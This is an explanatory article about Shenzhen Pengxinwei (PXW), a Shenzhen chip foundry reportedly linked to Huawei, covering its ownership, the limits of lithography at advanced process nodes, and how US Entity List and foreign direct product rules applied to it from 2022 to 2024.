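# Shenzhen Pengxinwei (PXW): the Huawei-linked chip fab and US export controls

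## What PXW is: founding, backers and factory plans

Shenzhen Pengxinwei IC Manufacturing (鹏芯微), or PXW, is a contract chipmaker in Shenzhen, in southern China. A city-owned investment group set it up in 2021, and it planned to start making chips in 2025. PXW has few publicly known customers, but it drew attention in Washington because press reports named Huawei as a very large expected buyer. The United States has tried to cut off Huawei, a Shenzhen telecoms and electronics company, from advanced chips. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department put PXW on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by US export rules.

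### Why Huawei needed a new chipmaker

Many companies that design chips have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The factory is called a fab. Its machines build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and each wafer yields many chips. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a label such as 28, 14 or 7 nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area. The labels began as measurements, but they no longer match any particular dimension on the chip.

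Huawei designs its chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and relied on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading foundry, to make its best ones. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. In 2020 it cut off Huawei's supply from TSMC by extending its rules to foreign companies that use American technology to make chips for HiSilicon. Huawei announced that production of its Kirin phone processors would stop from 15 September 2020.

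Huawei was already looking for a replacement. Clarke recalled in *Huawei, Shenzhen support creation of local foundry* that plans had surfaced in August 2020 for a 45 nm production line in Shanghai and a second Huawei fab, at an unspecified location, aimed at 28 nm. PXW was founded ten months later and reportedly planned to start at 28 nm. This suggests PXW may be the second fab, but Clarke did not identify it as such.

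A 28 nm plant would have solved only part of Huawei's problem. Clarke thought slightly older processes could keep the telecoms equipment business going but would do little for smartphones, where rivals were moving to 5 and 3 nm. Light Reading's *Has Huawei found a reliable chip supply channel?* similarly judged that 14 nm chips would probably be adequate for many networking components.

### One company, many names

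English-language sources use many names for PXW, so a reader can easily mistake it for more than one company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, listed it as PXW Semiconductor Manufactory Co., Ltd. in the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), along with seven aliases, including PengXinWei, PXWSemi, Peng Chip and Pengxin Micro. The last two are partial translations, because 芯 (*xin*) means "chip" and 微 (*wei*) means "micro".

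A more serious source of confusion is Shenzhen Pengxinxu Technology (鹏新旭), a sister firm. The middle character of its name, 新 ("new"), is pronounced like the 芯 in PXW's, so in Latin letters the two names differ only in the last syllable. Pengxinxu is also the firm English-language reports call Pensun. Its own Entity List entry gives PXX, PST and Shenzhen Pensun Technology as aliases. *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, an article by Tsai and Li in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, also treats PXW and Pensun as separate companies, though it spells Pensun's former name "Pengxinshu".

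The US government also distinguishes PXW from Pengxinxu. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gave Pengxinxu its own entry two years after PXW's. Both of PXW's addresses in the 2022 notice are in Pinghu, in Shenzhen's Longgang district, while Pengxinxu's entry has an address in Pingshan district.

### Who owns it

The best evidence on PXW's ownership is in the annual reports of Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group (SZMIIG), an investment company that the city created in May 2019 to put public money into strategic industries. SZMIIG's *2021年度报告* (2021 annual report) records that PXW was registered in June 2021 as a wholly owned subsidiary of Shenchao Technology Investment (深超科技), which SZMIIG wholly owned. SZMIIG's *2022年度报告* (2023) lists the city's state-assets commission as the group's only shareholder. On paper, then, PXW began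 as a company the city owned through two intermediate companies, with no Huawei shareholding in the chain.

SZMIIG is mostly a channel for capital. At the end of 2022 it had 62 employees and annual revenue of just under 40 million yuan, but its total assets had grown from 560 million yuan at the start to 38.9 billion. PXW was one of several chip investments it made in 2021. SZMIIG also founded SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment, bought the chipmaker Founder Microelectronics through Shenchao, and put 1.435 billion yuan into the Shenzhen plant of SMIC, China's largest foundry. A diagram in SZMIIG's 2021 report shows a local supply chain for power semiconductors, with "HiSilicon and other local designers" designing the chips and SiCarrier supplying the equipment, but does not include PXW.

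PXW's ownership is less well documented after 2021. In 2025 Tsai and Li wrote that SZMIIG "wholly owned" PXW and its Shenzhen sister firms, in an article that drew largely on South Korean media. The same article relays a 2023 Bloomberg report that Huawei and SZMIIG had both invested in PXW, which is hard to reconcile with sole city ownership unless Huawei's money took some form other than shares. An unsigned post on the industry forum SemiWiki says only that SZMIIG is a "major backer". The looser phrase "ultimately controlled", which is also used, fits the 2021 structure as well as "wholly owned" does, because SZMIIG held PXW through Shenchao.

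SZMIIG's later reporting does not settle the matter. Its 2022 report, published in June 2023, half a year after the US listing, names several other chip investments but not PXW. A parent company normally consolidates a subsidiary it controls, including any half-built factory. Yet SZMIIG's consolidated balance sheet for the end of 2022 has no figure for construction in progress and only 257 million yuan in fixed assets, when PXW's buildings were reportedly nearly finished. The ownership may have changed by then, SZMIIG may have held the shares without consolidating PXW, or another entity may have carried the building costs. SZMIIG's equity investments nearly quadrupled during the year, from 6.0 to 23.1 billion yuan, but the published report does not break them down by company.

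Accounts also differ on what sort of business PXW is. Lin's December 2022 DIGITIMES article, *US adds 36 Chinese entities into Entity List, including YMTC*, described it as a company that procures semiconductor equipment and materials. SZMIIG, its owner, described a foundry that would serve makers of car electronics, connected devices and mobile phones in the region around Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Hong Kong. The owner's description deserves more weight, and DIGITIMES has since moved towards it. Li's 2025 article, *Huawei's shadow fab (1)*, counted "Pengxin Micro" among three wafer foundries. The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to, because PXW had no production in late 2022 and buying equipment was probably much of what an outsider could see it doing.

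### The site, the staff and the timetable

Most of what the English-language press knows about the plant comes from a single October 2022 Bloomberg report. Clarke and Light Reading both summarised it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

According to Clarke's summary, PXW paid 158 million yuan (about $23 million) in December 2021 for a large parcel of land in Shenzhen, close to Huawei's headquarters. Press accounts put the plot at more than 30 football pitches. Satellite images showed the buildings nearing completion by the time of the Bloomberg report. The land purchase and the images are the most reliable evidence because other people can check them. They establish that someone built a large plant quickly, but not which machines went inside, and a fab's machines usually cost far more than its land and buildings. PXW had ordered chipmaking equipment by then, some of it from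 foreign suppliers, but Light Reading noted that nobody had explained how the company would get the more advanced tools.

A former Huawei executive ran PXW, according to Bloomberg. The company reportedly recruited engineers from the Shanghai foundry Hua Hong, Taiwan's United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), and Hongxin, a chip project in Wuhan that had collapsed. Hua Hong and UMC have long experience at 28 nm and older nodes, which would suit the first stage of the plan better than the later ones.

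That plan had production starting in 2025 at 28 nm, followed by 14 nm and then 7 nm. Light Reading mentions only 28 nm and 14 nm as PXW's aims; the 7 nm step comes from Clarke's account of the same Bloomberg report. SZMIIG gave no process node for PXW, so the whole sequence comes from Bloomberg's reporting rather than a city document.

PXW's owner, SZMIIG, wrote that PXW would build several production lines and gradually reach a capacity of more than 20,000 wafers by 2025. It did not say whether that meant per month or per year. Foundries usually quote monthly figures, and in the same report SZMIIG gave the planned capacity of SMIC's Shenzhen plant as 40,000 wafers a month. If PXW's figure is also monthly, it would be a substantial commercial fab, about half the size of the SMIC project. If the figure is annual, it comes to about 1,700 wafers a month, which is closer to a pilot line.

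### Why 7 nm is much harder than 28 nm

The main obstacle is lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure follows a simple formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k₁ accounts for everything else about the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

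The best machines of the older kind use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35. With a demanding but workable k₁ of 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nm, so neighbouring lines can sit about 80 nm apart. On a typical 28 nm process the tightest wiring is around 90 nm apart, so one exposure is enough. On a typical 7 nm process the wiring is around 40 nm apart and some transistor features are closer still, which is too fine for a single deep-ultraviolet exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print most such layers in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML sold them, and when PXW drew up its plans the Dutch government had not let it ship any to China.

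A fab without EUV can still make finer features by multiple patterning. In one version, engineers split a dense pattern across two or more masks, then expose and etch each part in turn so that the second set of lines falls between the first. In another, they print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each with a thin film, and strip away the original lines. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, and a second round turns the two into four. Every round adds coating, etching, cleaning and measuring steps, and the layers must line up to within a few nanometres.

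The extra steps also create more chances for failure. If each step leaves a fraction p of the chips undamaged, the share that survives n steps is pⁿ. For example, if p is 99.9%, about 61% of chips survive 500 steps, but only 37% survive 1,000. Losses in a real fab are less regular, but more steps still mean more machine time per wafer and fewer good chips.

Besides the change in lithography, the industry switched between 28 and 14 nm from flat transistors to ones that stand up from the silicon as thin fins, which require more precise etching and deposition. PXW would have had to learn to make these transistors before attempting 7 nm.

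Chipmakers can reach 7 nm without EUV. TSMC used deep-ultraviolet machines for its first 7 nm generation, which included Huawei's Kirin 980. Clarke noted that by 2022 SMIC had managed 14 nm and something close to 7 nm on older equipment. But both companies had years of experience in volume production when they tried it, and PXW had not yet made a chip.

### The Hongxin precedent

City money had recently failed to produce a working fab in Wuhan. Hongxin, which reportedly supplied some of PXW's engineers, began there in late 2017 with local government backing, planned capital of 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion) and the aim of making 14 and 7 nm chips. In November 2019 a court suspended its right to use the factory land after a dispute with an engineering contractor. In July 2020 a local government report disclosed a funding gap of 112.3 billion yuan. A district government took over the company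 in November 2020, and Hongxin dismissed all its staff in March 2021, three months before PXW registered.

Hongxin failed because most of its money never arrived. If 112.3 of the 128 billion yuan was missing, the project had secured at most about 16 billion, or a little over $2 billion. Light Reading, which raised Hongxin as a warning about PXW, therefore seems to have overstated the spending when it wrote that Hongxin "burnt through $19 billion without making a single wafer". PXW had the backing of a richer city and, if the reports about Huawei were right, a ready customer nearby. Its owner, SZMIIG, still warned in its 2021 report that Chinese cities were competing to build chip plants and that new projects would face stricter supervision.

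## PXW's reported place in Huawei's chip-fab network

Huawei does not appear in the chain of shareholders that founded PXW. Reports linking the two companies focus on who runs PXW, who will buy its chips and who is helping it build. Since 2023, many of these reports have also placed PXW in a wider group of chip plants, mostly owned by local governments, that Huawei reportedly supports, directs or controls.

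### How the network reportedly works

A city or provincial investment company sets up a chipmaker and pays for its land, buildings and machines. In PXW's case, the investment company was SZMIIG, which invests for the city of Shenzhen. Former Huawei staff take senior jobs at the chipmaker. Huawei lends engineers to help get the production lines working and buys much of what they make. The chipmaker orders its tools and materials in its own name.

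US officials worry most about those orders. A toolmaker knows it needs a licence to fill an order from Huawei, but an order from a new company backed by a city government gives no such warning. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer at Akin Gump, told Bloomberg that a supplier must investigate red flags but can otherwise take the customer's word. ZeroHedge's *Huawei To Dodge US Sanctions With ‘Secret’ Network Of Chip Factories* (2023) reproduced the remarks. PXW lost this advantage when the United States listed it 18 months after the company registered.

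In a Bloomberg report published in the South China Morning Post as *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei’s secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*, one unnamed person said US officials were also concerned that two Shenzhen toolmakers, SiCarrier and Pengjin, were acting as proxies to get restricted equipment for Huawei. This suspicion did not involve PXW.

### The 2022 report on PXW

Bloomberg's October 2022 article is still the main source for a direct tie between PXW and Huawei. It reported that a former Huawei executive ran PXW and that Huawei was expected to buy most or all of its output. Bloomberg cited unnamed people, and Huawei declined to comment.

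The claim about the executive is easier to check, since a manager's career usually leaves a public trail, but it is weaker evidence. Huawei is an enormous employer headquartered in the same city, and a new Shenzhen chip company would struggle to avoid hiring from it. The claim has also become stronger over time. Clarke wrote in *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network* (2023) that a former Huawei executive ran PXW. By 2025, Tsai and Li were writing that one had founded it. The executive may well have led the project from the start, but SZMIIG's annual report names a city-owned company as the founding shareholder.

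Huawei's expected purchases would be the stronger tie, but in 2022 they were still a forecast, and the plant had not made any chips. SZMIIG's description of PXW's market fits the forecast, since Huawei sells products in every field SZMIIG mentioned, but the description did not name Huawei as a customer.

### The trade-group warning of 2023

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a Washington trade group for chip companies, gave its members a presentation on Huawei in April 2023. Bloomberg saw the presentation and reported on it that August. According to TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei’s expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023), the SIA believed that Huawei had entered chip production in 2022, had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more. The SIA put state funding from Beijing and Shenzhen at around $30 billion.

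Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* named the companies involved. It reported that the acquired plants belonged to Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker, and Si'En, a chipmaker in Qingdao. Huawei was reportedly helping PXW and its sister firm Pengxinxu build their own plants, and SwaySure, a state-backed memory company in Shenzhen, would supply Huawei.

All of this comes from a trade group's account, which the public knows only through the press. The SIA played it down in a statement reproduced by ZeroHedge, saying that several news outlets had reported the developments months earlier and that it had "simply highlighted these news items" at a meeting about market trends. If so, the presentation partly summarized press reports, possibly including Bloomberg's own 2022 article on PXW, and should not count as a second independent source.

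The group's commercial interests are mixed. Members such as Intel and Samsung could face new Chinese competitors, while Applied Materials and ASML earn money by selling tools to Chinese plants.

The $30 billion estimate is hard to test. SZMIIG's total assets, including all its investments, were about $5.6 billion at the end of 2022. If the SIA's figure is right, most of the money must have come from elsewhere or had only been promised.

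The word "secret" in the headlines also fits PXW poorly, because Bloomberg had described the company ten months earlier and it was already on the Entity List. When Bloomberg asked about the presentation, BIS said it was no surprise that Huawei, Fujian Jinhua, PXW and others had sought state support, given the restrictions on them. The agency grouped the firms together but did not say that Huawei controlled PXW. Even the SIA's central warning, as reported in DCD's *Huawei accused of building secret supply network for chips*, was conditional: if Huawei was building plants under other companies' names without disclosing its role, it might be able to buy American tools indirectly.

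Members of Congress later based much of their case against PXW on the same press reports. In an October 2024 letter posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2024), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, called PXW one of Huawei's "clandestine entities". Their footnotes cite Bloomberg's stories on the SIA presentation and the building sites, an analysis by a German think tank, posts on Baidu's discussion and question-and-answer pages, and a Chinese blog. The letter is good evidence of what senior members of both parties believed, but it adds little about what Huawei did at PXW.

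### Taiwanese contractors at the building sites

Bloomberg's next investigation, in October 2023, drew on visits to two Shenzhen construction sites. According to an extract on the website OODA Loop, reporters went there in late August and identified the contractors from the names on workers' safety vests. At one large, nearly finished site they found a unit of Topco Scientific, which resells chip materials, and a subsidiary of L&K Engineering. At the other, across town, they found a subsidiary of United Integrated Services (UIS), a construction specialist. A fourth Taiwanese company, Cica-Huntek, had announced on its website that it had won contracts to build chemical supply systems for PXW and Pengxinxu. It removed the notice after Bloomberg asked about it.

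Two of the four companies therefore have a clear link to PXW. Cica-Huntek announced its contract, and Topco confirmed that it had worked there. 3DTested's *Taiwanese Companies Deny Helping Huawei Produce Chips*, citing DIGITIMES, reports that Topco said it treated waste water for PXW in a project in early 2022, before the US listing, and that it opposed supplying semiconductor materials to Huawei. UIS said its Chinese subsidiary had a contract with SwaySure to modify the inside of a plant, and it denied any direct involvement with Huawei. L&K's workers were seen beside Topco's, but this does not establish which client they were working for.

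A fab needs chemical supply and waste-water systems before it can process wafers, so these contracts are good evidence that PXW was fitting out a real factory. Topco's dates suggest the work began within months of the land purchase in December 2021. The contracts are much weaker evidence about Huawei, because PXW was the customer in each case.

Taiwan's government opened an inquiry. Economy minister Wang Mei-hua said her ministry would check whether the companies' work in China matched their investment approvals, according to a Reuters report on TechCentral. The maximum fine was T$25 million (about $0.8 million). All four companies denied wrongdoing. Wang told lawmakers that they were working on waste water and environmental projects, which are not among the core technologies that Taiwan restricts, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan to probe suppliers helping Huawei build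 chip plants under the radar*. The inquiry concerned Taiwanese permits, so it could have cleared or fined the contractors without deciding whether Huawei controlled PXW. A lawyer who had seen Bloomberg's findings thought much more information was needed to know whether anyone had broken US sanctions, according to Taiwan News (2023).

### Engineers, fab counts and satellite images

Several industry managers told Nikkei Asia that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at companies such as TSMC, Intel and Applied Materials, and had sent them to its production partners across China. The engineers sat in on the chipmakers' technical meetings and advised on production problems. Nikkei Asia's article, published in December 2024, also appeared in KrASIA as *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*.

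A Huawei task force had been helping Si'En for two years. In that time, Si'En had built two more plants and begun test production at 14 nm. Sources also described Huawei's support as instrumental to SwaySure's progress in memory chips. Huawei, Si'En and SwaySure did not respond to Nikkei Asia.

These sources are also anonymous, but there are several of them, and they describe specific activities at named companies, which do not include PXW. The article makes it more believable that Huawei also helps PXW, since SwaySure has the same city owner, but it does not report any such help.

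The South Korean trade publication The Elec made a much broader claim in 2025, which Tsai and Li relayed. It counted 11 fabs at seven firms that it said Huawei controlled directly or indirectly, and described PXW as the largest of the group. The count is difficult to reproduce. Tsai and Li's article attributes five production fabs to Si'En, two each to PXW and Pengxinxu, and, based on satellite analysis, three to SwaySure. That makes 12, without any for Jinhua or the Dongguan company on the list.

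The technical claims are even less reliable. Tsai and Li wrote that at least five of the fabs, including sites at PXW, Si'En and SwaySure, could reportedly make chips below 7 nm. Zuhair, citing the same Korean report in *Huawei Strengthens Its Grip Over The Chip Supply Chain*, gave the figure as 7 nm. Both versions are hard to reconcile with Nikkei Asia's account, in which Si'En was still testing 14 nm the previous December. PXW itself planned to start at 28 nm in 2025.

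The Elec relied on unnamed insiders for its report that Huawei controls the firms. One said that the industry regards all the firms as "being under Huawei" and that factory employees talk of Huawei operating them. Neither remark is a first-hand account of what Huawei did at PXW, though people in the industry may know that Huawei controls the firms.

Satellite images have not settled who runs which plant, because they can show a building's age and size but not its operator. In 2025 the Financial Times also drew on site visits and people close to the manufacturers to describe three neighbouring plants in Guanlan, on the edge of Shenzhen. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* summarises the findings: Huawei ran one plant itself, SiCarrier and SwaySure ran the others, and PXW and Pengxinxu were contract chipmakers with plants in the area. The Elec's sources disagreed,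 and thought the plant attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. In the Financial Times account, at least, PXW is a separate company near Huawei's own fab.

### The sister firms and what they make

PXW is most closely related to the other city-backed companies in Shenzhen. SwaySure, which makes DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, started in March 2022. Its registered capital was 5 billion yuan, all of it under Shenzhen state control, according to Chinese state media cited by EqualOcean. SiCarrier makes chipmaking equipment and was little known until it showed 13 types at a trade fair in March 2025, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. Si'En and Jinhua belong to other local governments' industrial plans, and the evidence for including them in the network comes from press and trade-group reports.

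| Firm | Owner | Reported product | Evidence for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | SZMIIG, through Shenchao, at founding in 2021 | Foundry chips, starting at 28 nm | SZMIIG's annual report |
| Pengxinxu (Pensun) | SZMIIG | Mobile-phone chips | Tsai and Li, drawing on Korean media |
| SwaySure | Shenzhen state assets, at founding in 2022 | DRAM | EqualOcean, citing Chinese state media |
| Si'En | Qingdao's state-assets commission oversees it | Chips for connected devices | Tsai and Li |
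| Jinhua | Local-government backing | DRAM | Tsai and Li, in general terms |
| SiCarrier | SZMIIG founded it | Chipmaking tools | SZMIIG's annual report |

Accounts conflict on what PXW makes. Most describe it as a foundry that makes logic chips, which process data, and plans to move from 28 nm to 7 nm. Others describe it as a maker of image sensors, which capture the picture in a phone camera, and radio chips, which handle wireless signals.

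Both descriptions could be accurate at different stages. Foundries make image sensors and radio chips for outside designers, often at 28 nm or older nodes, and a new fab could gain experience with those before trying advanced logic. SZMIIG's intended customers would buy either kind. Some writers may also have confused PXW with Pengxinxu. The safest description of PXW is a foundry that planned to start at 28 nm and reportedly hoped to make 7 nm logic later. The choice of product matters because image sensors and radio chips would help Huawei's phone business but would not give it AI processors.

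### The 2026 memory-plant reports and Huawei's denials

In July 2026, Li wrote in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (2026) that Huawei was reportedly working with the Chinese government and SwaySure, another company in the network, on a new memory plant in Shenzhen. DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) gave a target of 140,000 wafers a month, starting at 28 nm. That would be seven times PXW's planned capacity, if PXW's figure of 20,000 wafers is monthly.

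The evidence is thin. The technology site tbreak traced the details to a single account on X and noted that Wccftech, one of the outlets that spread them, had rated the story "plausible" at 55% confidence. Some of the details may also be old. The account claimed that a former TSMC director would be chief executive and a former executive of Elpida, a defunct Japanese memory maker, would be a strategist. A footnote in the 2024 congressional letter cites a June 2022 Chinese article whose headline already linked a former TSMC plant manager and Elpida's former president to a plan for a 12-inch DRAM plant. That president, Yukio Sakamoto, joined SwaySure, but he had died by the time Tsai and Li wrote about the company in 2025.

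Huawei's public position has hardened. It declined to comment on PXW in 2022, and later did not immediately answer Reuters about the SIA's claims, according to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), or about the Taiwanese contractors. By July 2026, TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* was reporting that Huawei denied the existence of the 11-fab network. it-daily's *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push* described Huawei as having rejected reports that it operates its own network of state-backed fabs. Neither article quotes the denial, and its wording would matter because a company could truthfully deny operating a fab while sending engineers there and buying its chips.

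### Support, control and ownership

Huawei supports PXW if it supplies engineers, orders or money that the plant needs. It controls PXW if it decides what the plant makes, who manages it and who gets the chips. It owns all or part of PXW if it holds shares. A big customer can support a supplier without controlling it, or control it through contracts and seconded managers without owning any shares.

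Support is the most likely of these. Bloomberg's sources described Huawei as the main expected customer, SIA said in its presentation that Huawei was helping with construction, and Nikkei Asia's sources said Huawei gave strategic support to SwaySure, which has the same city owner as PXW. These reports are not fully independent of one another, and nobody has published a supply contract or a record of payment from Huawei to PXW. But the reports are consistent, and PXW was founded in Shenzhen soon after Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier, which made Huawei an obvious customer.

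The case that Huawei controls PXW is weaker. The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the strongest claim in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, where it says it believes that a group of fabs with Huawei employees on staff is "Huawei owned and operated", but this is an analyst's judgement about the group. TechRadar argues that the US listings come close to officially confirming that the firms operate as one network. But the government can list a company because of a future risk, and people familiar with the 2024 deliberations did not know whether the Commerce Department had further evidence of links to Huawei. In *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Hmaidi (2024) argued that Huawei hides its role and often works under other companies' names, but acknowledged that outsiders do not know who does what.

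The best ownership document shows that PXW began as a wholly city-owned company, which is evidence against a Huawei stake. Huawei does take stakes in other companies. It has backed more than 60 chip companies through investment arms such as its subsidiary Hubble, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei-Related Firms Spur China’s Chip Buildout Across Materials, Photoresist, and EDA* (2025). The main evidence for a stake in PXW is still Bloomberg's 2023 statement that Huawei had invested in it, which gives neither the amount nor the form of the investment. A loan or an advance payment for chips would also count as support.

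## How US export controls apply to PXW

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), US officials can list a company for posing a significant risk of acting against US security or foreign policy interests, so they did not have to prove that Huawei supports, controls or owns PXW. Since December 2022, suppliers have needed a licence to send PXW anything that falls under the EAR, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will normally refuse one. At first, many chipmaking tools built outside the United States did not fall under the EAR. Two years later, BIS extended the rules to more of these tools, but largely exempted those shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and other allied countries.

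### What an Entity listing does

The EAR apply to American-made goods, software and technology, to anything shipped from the United States, and to some foreign-made products. Once a company is on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it some or all of these items, and most licence exceptions no longer apply. The requirement covers exports from the United States, onward shipments from other countries and transfers within China. A Chinese firm would therefore need a licence to resell a used American machine to PXW. The listing does not stop anyone from buying PXW's chips.

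The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments also vote. According to BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), the committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list. The committee must base each listing on "specific and articulable facts", but BIS published only a short statement of its grounds for listing PXW, without the facts behind it.

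### The wording of the 2022 listing

BIS announced PXW's listing on 15 December 2022, and it took effect the next day. The notice appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 19 December (87 FR 77505). Goods already aboard a carrier to PXW on 16 December could still be delivered if they had been shipped to fill an actual order.

BIS said in *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) that it listed PXW because the company "represents a risk of diversion to a party on the BIS Entity List". BIS did not name that party. In the next paragraph, it gave a similar reason for listing the memory maker Yangtze Memory, its Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage, but there it named the parties, including Huawei and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision.

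Huawei is still the obvious candidate in PXW's case, since Bloomberg had reported on the two companies two months earlier. But BIS did not explain why it left the name out, so the listing is weak evidence of a Huawei tie. It shows that a majority of the committee saw a diversion risk, but not whether the committee knew more than the press had reported.

The notice also doesn't make clear what PXW might divert. In its press release, BIS said the risk for PXW and the other three companies included diversion of items they produced, which for a foundry means chips. Huawei could therefore benefit from American tools at PXW even if PXW never transferred the tools themselves.

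PXW's entry requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including whole machines, spare parts and software updates. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve.

### How a foreign-made tool could avoid the rules

PXW's listing applied only to items already subject to the EAR. A tool made abroad can become subject to the EAR because of what it contains or how it was made.

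The test of what is in it is the de minimis rule. The supplier works out the share of controlled US content:

US share = value of controlled US parts and software ÷ price of the finished tool

"Controlled" content means parts and software that would need a US licence if shipped separately to the same country. For China, the tool usually comes under the EAR if more than 25% of it is controlled content.

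Suppose a foreign company sells PXW an etching machine for $10 million, and the machine contains $1.8 million of controlled US parts. The US share is 18%, so the machine is not subject to the EAR under this test, even though PXW is on the Entity List. The supplier could ship it without a US licence, although its own government might require a licence.

The foreign direct product rules can bring a tool or other product under US controls because of how it was made, even if it has no American parts. They can apply when the maker used certain US technology or software, or equipment derived from either. BIS applies the rules only to particular combinations of products, destinations and customers, and it marks some of those customers with a numbered footnote in their Entity List entries.

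In the 2022 notice, BIS gave Footnote 4 to 21 organisations connected with AI chips, including several companies in the group of the Chinese AI-chip designer Cambricon. PXW's entry had no footnote. BIS did not explain the difference, but the companies had different needs. A chip designer without a factory depends on foundries, so a rule on foreign-made chips can cut off its supply. PXW was building a factory and needed tools, and its entry did not restrict foreign tools below the 25% threshold for US content.

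Huawei's own Entity List entry narrowed this gap. BIS had tightened its foreign-product rule against Huawei in 2020. The rule could cover a tool made with certain US technology if the supplier knew the tool would make chips that Huawei had ordered. A supplier to PXW therefore had a legal reason to ask who PXW's customers would be, but in 2022 Huawei was still only expected to place orders.

### The October 2022 rules on advanced fabs

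PXW also faced controls on China's whole chip industry, which BIS had issued ten weeks before the listing. The limits on chipmaking items took effect on 7 October, those on Americans' support for certain Chinese fabs on 12 October, and those on advanced chips and supercomputers on 21 October (BIS, 2022).

How much these rules affect a fab depends on what it makes. A supplier needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item will be used to make chips at a Chinese facility that produces advanced-node chips. Advanced-node logic chips are roughly those of the 16/14 nm generation or newer, including chips built with fin-shaped transistors.

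The first stage of PXW's plan, at 28 nm, was on the permitted side of this line, but the 14 nm and 7 nm stages were not. The listing meant that an American tool needed a licence whatever the process node. Without it, a supplier could have treated PXW as an ordinary 28 nm plant for much of what it wanted to buy.

Neither measure covered the 18% machine, because the rule on advanced fabs also applies only to items subject to the EAR. The October limits on Americans, however, covered their work, so an American engineer could need a licence to help install a foreign machine at an advanced fab even if the machine itself did not need one.

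### From PXW to its sister firms

PXW's listing did not cover other chipmakers with the same owner. By March 2024, US officials were weighing sanctions on several companies in the reported Huawei network, according to Bloomberg. In October 2024, two members of Congress cited PXW's listing to argue for listing its sister firms.

In a letter of 16 October 2024 posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to act on Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Si'En, none of which was on the Entity List. They argued that BIS had listed PXW for diversion risk, that SZMIIG, a city investor, ultimately controlled PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, and that the sister firms also had reported ties to Huawei. They wrote that it "stands to reason" that the sister firms carried the same risk.

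The shared owner adds little to this argument. BIS did not cite PXW's ownership as a reason in 2022, and SZMIIG had also invested in companies such as SMIC that nobody describes as Huawei fronts. Shared ownership also can't support the argument for Si'En, which has a different owner. The argument therefore depends mostly on the reported ties to Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed all three companies on 2 December 2024, less than seven weeks after the letter. Officials had been considering the decision since at least March, so the timing does not show that the letter caused it. This time BIS named Huawei, writing that the three companies, along with SiCarrier and several others, posed a significant risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts to support China's goal of producing advanced chips at home.

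The same notice tightened PXW's entry, in a separate passage covering seven companies already on the list. BIS wrote that it wanted to make it harder for them to get foreign-made items that could support advanced-node production, and it linked the group to "diversion or military modernization risks". BIS has named Huawei in its grounds for listing PXW's sister firms, but not in either notice's passage on PXW.

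PXW's terms are also stricter than those of its sister firms in Shenzhen. BIS reviews applications to supply Pengxinxu and SwaySure case by case if they involve less advanced tools and other items outside a specified group. For PXW, it presumes denial for all items, a policy the 2024 notice did not change. The difference is odd, given that PXW planned to start at 28 nm. In a second letter to Raimondo, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), Moolenaar called the softer terms "special carve outs" and saw no national security reason for them.

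### The same tool under Footnote 5

BIS tightened PXW's entry by adding Footnote 5, a new designation that extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made chipmaking tools. It applied the designation to 16 companies and institutes, nine of them new to the list. Changing PXW's existing entry required a unanimous vote under the committee's rules. The change took effect on 2 December 2024, and suppliers had until 31 December to comply.

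The details are in a companion rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS wrote there that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying tools made outside the United States with American technology, or with components that depended on it. The rule deals with this in two ways:

- **Content:** the 25% threshold no longer applies if the tool contains a US-origin chip and is going to a Footnote 5 company.
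- **Production:** the tool comes under the EAR if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment derived from them, or if the tool contains a part, such as a chip, made with that equipment.

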